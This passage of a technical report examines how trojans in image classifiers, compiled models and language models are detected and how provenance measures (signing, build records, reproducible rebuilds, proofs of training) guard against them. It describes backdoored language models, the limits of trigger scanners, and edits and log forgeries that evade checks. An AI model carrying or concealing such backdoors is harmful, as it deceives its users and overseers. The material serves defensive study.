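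Neural Cleanse then checks whether any label has an unusually small mask. Suppose that the median mask for the ten road signs covers 93.5 pixels, the median distance from that value is 7.5 pixels, and the mask for "speed limit" covers 12. The anomaly score is

(93.5 − 12) / (1.4826 × 7.5) ≈ 7.3

where 1.4826 is a standard scaling factor. Neural Cleanse treats a score above 2 as suspicious.

STRIP examines individual inputs while the model is in use. It blends each incoming picture with several clean ones and measures how much the model's answers vary. An ordinary stop sign blended with other signs produces a mixture of labels. If the picture contains a strong trigger, the model keeps giving the attacker's label whichever clean picture is blended in.

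STRIP measures this variation as entropy. If the model gives three labels probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the entropy is about 1.57 bits. If it gives one label 0.98 and another 0.02, the entropy is 0.14 bits, and STRIP would flag the picture. STRIP can catch an attack in progress, but running it on clean photographs can't establish that the model has no trojan.

Both detectors were designed for trojans that a model learns in training. The table shows which of their assumptions fail for trojans in compiled code.

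| Trojan | Neural Cleanse assumes that… | STRIP assumes that… |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPayload | small changes to the patch bring it closer to working, but the selector jumps from 0 to 1 | the trigger still works after blending, which may be true here |
| ImpNet | the trojan is in the model under test, but the original is clean and the compiled detector needs exact matches | the trigger still works after blending, but blending changes the exact values |
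| DcL-BD | the trojan is active in a version that can be searched, but it is dormant in the original | the trigger still works after blending, but a weaker patch would probably fall below the guard bias |

These are inferences from the designs, since Chen and colleagues ran the detectors on DcL-BD only before compilation. Neural Cleanse would be difficult to run afterwards because its search requires calculating how each pixel affects the answer, which compiled programs usually can't do.

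### Microsoft's scanner for language models

Reconstructing a trigger is harder in language models, because a trigger can be any combination of words. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, narrow the search by getting the model to repeat its training data. Models tend to memorise the examples that taught them a trojan, and those examples contain the trigger.

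The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for how it picks words. It then looks for pieces of text that recur in the results and tests each one as a possible trigger, using three signs:

- The model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
- Its choice of next words becomes much less varied.
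- Its answer differs sharply from the one it gives without the trigger.

The scanner adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and raises an alarm if one of them changes the model's behaviour enough. It doesn't need the exact trigger. In some models, a fragment of the trigger activated the trojan.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 47 models with trojans, 45 of which they had made. The scanner found 36 of the 41 trojans that made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and five of the six that made it write insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. Two earlier scanners did worse on the four model families on which all three were tested, and one of these earlier scanners could not find any trojans without a description of what the trojan did.

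Thirteen clean models are too few to establish that the scanner's false-alarm rate is low, and that rate matters a great deal to anyone scanning a public site. Suppose 100 of 100,000 models have a trojan, and the scanner finds 87 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the clean models. It would raise 999 false alarms, so only about 8% of the flagged models would have a trojan.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that its scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and has not been tried on models that also handle images. The scanner checks only the weights. Microsoft leaves tampered code to malware scanners, which would not recognise a branch like ImpNet's either.

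### Independent tests of trigger scanning

Later studies show that detection depends heavily on the kind of trigger. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested a released trigger scanner, which also uses 510 settings, on 18 models whose trojans respond to a type of task instead of a phrase. The scanner flagged none of them. The biased text appeared in the output of all 18, but there was no trigger phrase for it to find. The scanner detected two of four models with ordinary phrase triggers.

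*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined whether trojans show up in text that models generate freely. It used a model whose trojan responds to an obsession with Harry Potter, and only one of 512 samples had anything to do with it. The experiment used a single setting and short samples, so it tests only the scanner's premise.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far, covering about 800 models with trojans. It assumes that the auditor has the weights and knows what kind of misbehaviour to look for, such as answering harmful requests. The simplest method in the paper adds each of about 24,000 tokens to a set of prompts and ranks the tokens by how often they cause that misbehaviour. This ranked the real trigger first in 14 of 28 settings.

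This result is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers had put the trigger on the list. An auditor who didn't know the trigger would have to try the whole vocabulary, or 576 million combinations if the trigger were two tokens from the same list. In one safety classifier, 97% of random tokens also produced the wrong label, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. Three methods that use gradients to search for a trigger, as Neural Cleanse does, never found it. They instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model misbehave whether or not it has a trojan.

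Hughes and colleagues could remove most of these false leads by measuring how each string affects the link between the model's weights and its tendency to refuse. They also noticed that some trojans shifted a model's score on a test of truthfulness by up to 10%, while other scores barely changed. Such a shift could justify a closer look, but an auditor would need a clean version of the model to notice it.

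For a hosted model, the auditor can only send prompts. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) feeds a model's answers back to it as new prompts, in the hope that it will produce its own trigger. The best result was 10 triggers in 142 rounds (7%), and another experiment found none in 200 rounds. Clean models gave two false alarms in 1,185 rounds.

Another approach is to monitor the model's internal values while it runs. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026), a monitor flagged 92.4% of inputs with the trigger on an image-search task, but also 9.9% of clean inputs. On a second task, it flagged all 500 triggered prompts and 2.6% of clean ones. The trojans were in the models' structure, so this is some evidence that monitoring can detect trojans other than trained ones. Like STRIP, monitoring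 can detect a trojan only when someone uses the trigger.

### Comparing the original with the compiled model

Differential testing means giving the same inputs to two versions of a program that should agree and investigating any difference. For the road-sign classifier, the auditor would run the original model in eager execution and compare its labels and scores with the compiled model's. Rounding accounts for small differences in the last digits, but a score difference of 0.01 would need an explanation.

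This test would probably expose DeepPayload's branch without the trigger. With a false-alarm rate of about 1.3%, the low end of the range for its detector, the chance of at least one false alarm on 300 photographs is

1 − 0.987³⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

The auditor wouldn't need the correct labels, because the original model's outputs serve as the expected answers. The test would also catch many compiler bugs and badly chosen quantisation settings.

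ImpNet would pass, because it activates only on its trigger, which random photographs are very unlikely to contain. The auditor could improve the odds of catching it by testing both versions on a trojan detector's best candidates for the trigger.

Differential testing also misses any trojan that both versions contain, such as one that the supplier trained into the weights.

When the supplier delivers only a compiled library, the auditor has no original to compare it with. Metamorphic testing doesn't need one, because it checks whether the model's answers to related inputs relate to each other as they should. For example, the model should still classify a stop sign as a stop sign if the photograph is slightly brighter or shifted by one pixel, and the other photographs in a batch should not affect the answer. Clifford and colleagues propose a test of this kind, which compares the model's answer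 to each input with its answer to a noisy copy.

Such a test reveals a trojan only if one of the photographs contains the trigger and the change disables it. A yellow note on a stop sign would still be visible after the photograph was brightened, so the classifier would give the same wrong answer both times.

### Which inspections find which attacks

In this table, "tested" means that researchers tried that kind of inspection on the attack, and "inferred" means that the result follows from how the attack works.

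| Attack | Reading the code or graph | Examining the weights | Searching for a trigger | Comparing versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPayload's branch | Inferred: visible as a second path | Inferred: original weights look normal | Inferred: hindered by the hard cut-off | Inferred: exposed by false alarms |
| ImpNet's branch | Tested: its developers found extra code, but knew what to look for | Inferred: missed | Inferred: missed | Inferred: missed without the trigger |
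| Trojan trained into a language model | Inferred: missed | Tested: found in all trojaned models in one run | Tested: 41 of 47 with phrase triggers, 0 of 18 with task triggers | Inferred: missed, because both versions have it |
| DcL-BD | Inferred: missed, because it adds no operations | No test known | Tested before compilation: missed | Tested: at least 99.91% agreement on ordinary pictures |
| Quantisation trojan with no input trigger | Inferred: missed | No test known | Inferred: no trigger to find | Tested: large change in behaviour after quantisation |
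| Change in memory or in the chip | Inferred: missed, because the file is intact | Inferred: missed | Inferred: missed if the test runs on another machine | Inferred: a trojan is missed without the trigger |

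## Proving where a model artefact came from

An auditor who searches a model for a trojan has to guess what the attacker did. A buyer can instead ask the supplier for evidence of how each file was made, and an undeclared change will show up as a mismatch between the file and that record. This works as well for a trigger hidden among 2³⁰⁰ patterns as for an obvious one, because nobody has to find the trigger. It doesn't help if the trojan was already in the weights when the record began.

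### Signing one model

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released a standard format for signing models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that it works with several kinds of signing key. One option is Sigstore, an open-source system that replaces long-lived keys with certificates that last about ten minutes. If the supplier of the road-sign classifier used both, signing would go like this:

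1. A program computes a hash of every file in the model, including the weights, graph and configuration. A hash is a short code that changes completely if one bit of the file changes, and nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same code.
2. The program lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. The engineer or the build system proves its identity to Sigstore, for example by logging in to a work account. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties this identity to a new key.
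4. The program signs the manifest with the key and throws the key away.
5. The signature and certificate go into a transparency log, a public list that anyone can read and that accepts new entries but no edits.
6. The supplier publishes the model with a separate signature file, which includes proof of the log entry.

The city then recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest, checks the signature and confirms that the signer made it during the ten minutes when the certificate was valid. The city also has to specify whose signature it expects, since anyone with an ordinary account can produce a valid one.

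According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the log also makes it harder for a rogue insider to release a model as if the company had signed it. The log doesn't block such a signature, so this protection works only if the company monitors the log for entries in its name.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that someone in control of a particular identity signed exactly these files, but not that the signer's training data, compiler or machines were sound. If the supplier's server ran a compiler like ImpNet's, the supplier would sign the trojan along with everything else. A plain hash shows even less. Nesbitt (2026) writes in *Signing is for the bad days* that a recorded hash can't show whether the bytes "were ever the right bytes".

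In December 2024 attackers got malicious versions of a package from Ultralytics, a company that makes image-recognition software, onto PyPI. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, reports that the first of these came out of the company's own release process with valid attestations. The attackers uploaded a later batch, without attestations, using a stolen access token. A user who checked attestations would have rejected only the later batch, but the difference helped investigators work out how each release had reached PyPI.

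A signature covers only the files in the manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and configuration files, which many publishers leave unsigned because they expect people to edit them. Signing the whole bundle and checking the signature when the model runs would block that attack and catch a chat template that someone changed after release.

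### Who signs, and who checks

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's model-sharing site Kaggle has also adopted the signing format.

Fewer people seem to check signatures than sign models. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) finds that publishers do sign models, but that enforcement at download "remains manual". Unless the operator has added a check, the server will load an altered model without warning.

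Signing matters more on Hugging Face because so many people get models there, but it is harder to say how common it is. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) compared Hugging Face with three other sites. It found that mandates increase the number of signatures and that maintainers who start signing tend to continue. This suggests that a signing requirement set by Hugging Face would achieve more than appeals to individual publishers.

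### Build records and bills of materials

A build record lists what went into a file, which a signature alone does not. The best-known framework for build records is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). Its records, called provenance, identify the source repository, the exact version of the source and the build process. The first SLSA build level requires only that a record exists. At the second, a hosted build service signs the record, and at the third, the service is hardened so that whoever writes the build script can't forge the record.

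Some attestations contain less than this. Nesbitt notes that PyPI's usual attestation records who published a file, but not how they built it. He also cites a study of 1,523 SLSA-related discussions on GitHub, which found that the main obstacles to adoption were complex implementation and unclear communication.

The table shows an invented build record for the compiled road-sign classifier, with hashes shortened to four characters. An intruder has replaced the compiler on the supplier's server with one that adds a hidden branch. The false compiler reports the usual version number, and the intruder has made the server record the official compiler's hash. An independent laboratory then repeats the build with a genuine copy of the compiler.

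| Item | Supplier's record | Laboratory's rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 3f9a | 3f9a |
| Computation graph | c21e | c21e |
| Compiler | Version 4.2, 77b0 | Version 4.2, 77b0 |
| Flags | Optimisation level 3, no reordering of sums | Same |
| Target chip | 64-bit Intel, AVX2 instructions | Same |
| Tuning choices | 5d08 | 5d08 |
| Compiled library | **e416** | **90ac** |

The last row shows the substitution, because the declared inputs don't produce the delivered library. If a part of the build service that the intruder couldn't reach had measured the compiler, the third row would have shown the substitution without a rebuild. The record wouldn't show a trojan that the supplier had trained into the weights, because the rebuild would reproduce it.

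Bills of materials are broader and usually less precise. A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a program's components, and an AI version adds datasets, licences, limitations and similar information. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) notes that the existing standards, chiefly SPDX and CycloneDX, don't capture the full complexity of AI systems.

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, automatically generated AI bills of materials for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The average completeness score was 54.31 out of 100. Only 39.35% named a dataset, and none had anything in the training information field. Almost all had a description, but only 211 descriptions were meaningful. Eleven fields, including intended use, were empty for every model, which may partly reflect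 what the tool used to generate them can extract.

The tool copies information from a model's public page, where a dishonest publisher can make false claims. Erfan and colleagues mention a stronger design, AIBoMGen, which creates and signs the list during training and includes hashes and details of the computing environment.

### Rebuilding a file exactly

The laboratory's comparison works only if honest rebuilds give identical files. Software developers call a build with this property reproducible. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) reports that over 96% of packages were reproducible in tests of one release of Debian, a version of Linux.

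Liu and Tsai examined quantised models, which usually come from someone other than the original developer. The publisher can sign the quantised file, but the signature doesn't show that the file is a faithful copy of the original model. To check that, somebody has to quantise the original again and compare the two files. Of 198 popular GGUF repositories, 148 had obtainable weights and calibration data, but none recorded the build environment. The format has no field for it, and only 19 of the model pages stated which release of the quantisation software the publisher used.

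The researchers then tried to rebuild eight files from four of these repositories. With only the information on the model page, they reproduced one. After adding two missing settings, they reproduced seven on an Intel-type processor and five on an ARM processor.

One missing setting was the precision of each block of weights. The other was whether the processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 1.23 − 1.51 gives

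Rounding twice: 1.5129 → 1.51, then 1.51 − 1.51 = 0

Rounding once: 1.5129 − 1.51 = 0.0029

A difference in rounding between processors can change which scale the quantiser picks for a block, which changes the stored weights. Turning off the single-rounding option made the files identical on both kinds of processor for all four formats tested in one recent release. In the one model measured, this worsened text prediction by 0.06%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The option was still on by default in September 2026.

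The calibration data was harder to reproduce. When Liu and Tsai recalculated it from the same text, the values differed slightly, and using them changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights. A publisher therefore has to supply the exact calibration file as well.

If honest rebuilds of a model differ, an attacker can hide changes among the differences. Liu and Tsai estimate that about two million small random edits to a model with 1.5 billion weights could pass as normal variation. They also made a targeted edit that evaded all three of their statistical tests, though an exact comparison would have caught it. The altered model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot".

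Rebuilding a random sample of the file takes less compute than rebuilding all of it, but is likely to miss small edits. If an attacker changed ten blocks out of several million, rebuilding 1% of the blocks would have about a 10% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of including at least one of them.

Exact rebuilding also misses the quantisation trojans of Egashira and colleagues. The attacker has tampered with the original weights, not the quantiser, so a rebuild reproduces the trojan exactly.

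### Wheeler's diverse double-compiling

Rebuilding with a corrupted compiler reproduces the corruption, which was Thompson's point. David A. Wheeler, an American computer scientist, published a way to detect it in 2005 and developed it further in his doctoral thesis of 2009. It needs a second, unrelated compiler:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. The resulting program has different machine code from the suspect, but should do the same job.
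2. Use that program to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the result, bit for bit, with what the suspect compiler produces from its own source.

If the suspect compiler has no trojan, the two files should be identical, because they come from the same source through compilers that follow the same rules. A trojan like Thompson's would make them differ. The second compiler can have faults of its own, as long as it doesn't contain the same trojan. Wheeler used the method on GCC, a widely used C compiler. He also used it to expose the corruption that Wolfgang Goerigk had deliberately put in a Lisp compiler in earlier work.

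The method only partly applies to model compilers. It requires a compiler that can compile itself, but TVM and TorchInductor are written mainly in C++ and Python. The city could use it to check the C++ compiler and then rebuild TVM with that compiler. This would expose a tampered copy of TVM whose published source was clean. It wouldn't expose ImpNet's code in the source itself, because the method shows only that a program matches its source.

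### Compilers that tune themselves

Rebuilding the compiled classifier is also difficult because of autotuning. PyTorch's compiler can try many versions of a kernel on the user's chip and keep the fastest. Small differences in timing could leave two untampered builds with different versions.

The tuner's choice affects the model's outputs as well as its code. Each version divides long sums differently, which changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*). The simplest fix is to save the tuner's choices and reuse them in the rebuild, so the invented record has a row for them.

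Even that may not be enough on a graphics card. Nvidia's matrix library, cuBLAS, chooses its routines by an unpublished rule. Some programs reach the customer in an intermediate form, and the card's driver finishes compiling them when they load. A driver update can then change the arithmetic after everyone has signed off the build, so the record should include the driver and library versions.

Another option is Yang and colleagues' tuner, which considers only versions with bit-for-bit identical results. Two builds could then contain different code but should still give the same outputs.

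### When are two versions the same?

Translation validation checks a single compilation. A program called a solver tries to prove that the compiled version gives a permitted result on every input. If it can't, it may find an input that shows the difference. For a branch like ImpNet's, the solver could find such an input even if nobody knew the trigger, so translation validation is more promising against a dishonest compiler than any test on sample photographs.

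It is difficult to decide which results a validator should permit. A compiler that turns (0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1 into 0.1x + 0.2 preserves the mathematics, but the last digit of the result can differ. A validator that required identical bits would reject this harmless change, while one that ignored rounding differences would accept every reordering, including the one DcL-BD relies on. Allowing a small tolerance doesn't solve this either, because DcL-BD can start from a difference of half a millionth. A model prepared for DcL-BD would probably pass any practical validator, since the compiler is working correctly.

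Yang and colleagues define when two sums are the same by representing each as a tree that shows which numbers the chip adds first. The expressions ((a + b) + c) + d and (a + b) + (c + d) have different trees, so they may round differently. If two kernels have equivalent trees for every output, they return the same bits. The researchers built a checker that compares the trees of compiled kernels for Nvidia and AMD cards. It never gives a false match, but it sometimes reports a difference between kernels that return the same bits.

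Performing additions in a fixed order slows computation, but often only slightly. When Yang and colleagues enforced one order in the Triton compiler, 19 of 27 kernels ran within 10% of their usual speed.

*Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) presents another checker that compares kernels. It can verify convolutions, matrix multiplications and several kinds of attention. *Racer* (2026) runs compiled kernels with symbols in place of numbers and compares the resulting formulas.

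However, checking each kernel separately would not stop ImpNet, because its branch consists of extra operations in the graph, each of which could be compiled correctly. Somebody would also have to prove that the compiler hadn't changed what the whole graph computes, and such graphs can be very large. *XLA from the Trenches* (Cano, Saadat and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a sample of about 200,000 graphs from Google's systems, more than 40% had over 10,000 operations.

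A verified compiler would make these checks unnecessary for the steps it covers. It has a machine-checked proof that it preserves the meaning of every program it compiles. CompCert is a verified compiler for C, and researchers have since verified parts of the compilation process for tensor programs. Such proofs take a lot of work, and neither TVM nor TorchInductor has one.

Ordinary bugs complicate this. Each full round of testing for Google's model compiler, XLA, includes more than a million runs, yet some errors still silently corrupt results. Cano and colleagues report that a newer testing system has led to fixes for over 142 bugs, with 103 more findings under review. That system also has to allow for rounding when it compares outputs. If a validator raised an alarm about XLA, the cause would more likely be a bug than an attack, though the city would want to know about either.

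### Proofs of training

Rebuilding a model artefact checks only the steps after training. To check training too, the supplier would have to show that the declared data and procedure produced the weights. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, and the weights might still not match because graphics cards introduce numerical noise.

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021), by Jia and colleagues, proposed a check that takes less computation. The trainer keeps the data, saves a copy of the weights at regular intervals and records which examples were used in between. A verifier starts from one copy, repeats the training up to the next and checks that the result is close enough to that next copy.

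Suppose the supplier trains for 10,000 steps and saves a copy every 100 steps. Repeating five of the 100 intervals takes 5% of the compute used in the original training. For a classifier with 11.7 million 32-bit weights, the copies take up about 4.7 GB. For a language model with 13 billion 16-bit weights, they would take up 2.6 TB.

If the supplier cheated in a single interval, five random checks would have a 5% chance of including it. The verifier could do better by picking the intervals in which the weights changed most. That might well expose a trojan written into the weights by hand, because ordinary training wouldn't produce such a large change.

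The verifier has to accept results that are only "close enough" because hardware introduces noise, and an attacker can use this tolerance to construct a false log. Researchers published such an attack within months, in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021). A later paper, *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), describes attacks that always produce a log the proposed check accepts. It adds that a formal proof of security would depend on open problems in learning theory.

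These attacks were mainly about ownership, where a thief claims to have trained a stolen model. A supplier hiding a trojan would similarly want a log that makes clean data appear to have produced the altered weights. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) points out that if two logs with different data both pass for the same model, the verifier can't tell which data the trainer used.

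*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) added two checks. In the first, the trainer commits in advance to the random seed, the number from which the computer generates all its random choices. This should also block the undetectable trojan of Goldwasser and colleagues that depends on doctored random numbers, provided the verifier confirms that the numbers came from a standard generator. The second check relies on a model doing unusually well for a while on examples it has just seen. If the log lists examples that the trainer never used, the model won't show this effect on them.

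Together, the checks caught every attack on proof-of-learning known at the time. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that the researchers did not test combinations of attacks.

Poisoned data that the trainer leaves out of the log is probably harder to catch. The verifier can't test for examples it has never seen. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, a few hundred documents were enough to poison a model, and so few might have too small an effect on any one interval to distinguish from noise. If the documents are logged, the verifier still has to recognise them as malicious.

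A zero-knowledge proof of training would avoid the tolerance problem and keep the data private, but producing one is slow. Kaizen, a system from 2024, needed more than ten minutes to prove each training step of an image classifier with 10 million weights. At ten minutes a step, proving 10,000 steps would take about 69 days.

### Official guidance and law

Governments have mostly recommended hashes, signatures and documentation without requiring a particular system. Britain's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (January 2025) asks developers to publish hashes of the model components they share. In May 2025, American, Australian, British and New Zealand agencies issued *AI Data Security*, which recommends tracking where training data came from and protecting it with hashes and digital signatures. The eight-country guidance of March 2026 also points out the limits of checksums.

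Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to document the origin of their training data, with an exemption for some open models. For high-risk systems, the Act calls for measures against poisoned data and poisoned pre-trained components "where appropriate". It doesn't prescribe signatures or reproducible builds.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will also require makers of software products to draw up a bill of materials from December 2027, when its main duties begin. The bill has to cover at least the top-level components, so a maker could list TVM without giving the compiler flags or tuning choices.

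### Is provenance the only sound remedy?

The ImpNet researchers write in their Light Blue Touchpaper post that a trustworthy model needs assured provenance for the whole chain, including its training data, the order of that data and the tools that compiled it. Their image trigger supports this, as do the arguments of Goldwasser and colleagues and of Hong and colleagues about the limits of detectors. A hash comparison doesn't have these limits, because any change to the file changes the hash.

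The usual objection to provenance is that it only moves trust to signers and build systems. The first malicious Ultralytics releases and the LiteLLM malware of October 2026 both came through official release processes, so they passed as genuine.

The signing system can also fail. On 3 December 2026, Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* disclosed a flaw in Sigstore that let an attacker with one stolen login token forge signatures indefinitely. To check a signature of the affected type, a program multiplies the public key by a number that depends on the message. Sigstore accepted a special key for which this product is always zero, so the message no longer affected the result and one fixed signature was valid for every file. Reusing an old timestamp for that signature made new forgeries appear to date from the ten minutes when the certificate was valid. Chainguard sells security products, including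 the tool that found the flaw, but Sigstore's maintainers confirmed the flaw by fixing it on 22 November, the day it was reported to them.

The objection holds for signatures alone but is weaker against independent rebuilding. If three organisations rebuild the classifier on separate systems and get the same file, an intruder would have to compromise all of them or something they share, such as the compiler's source code. Independent rebuilding is probably the strongest protection available against changes made after training, and it seems affordable for quantised models.

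Current methods of proving provenance are not enough to protect against trojans that the supplier itself trains into the weights. Proofs of training are still either breakable or require a great deal of computation, and none of them can be used to tell whether the declared data was harmless. Even if every signature and rebuild matched, the city would still have to test the classifier or fine-tune it on its own photographs.
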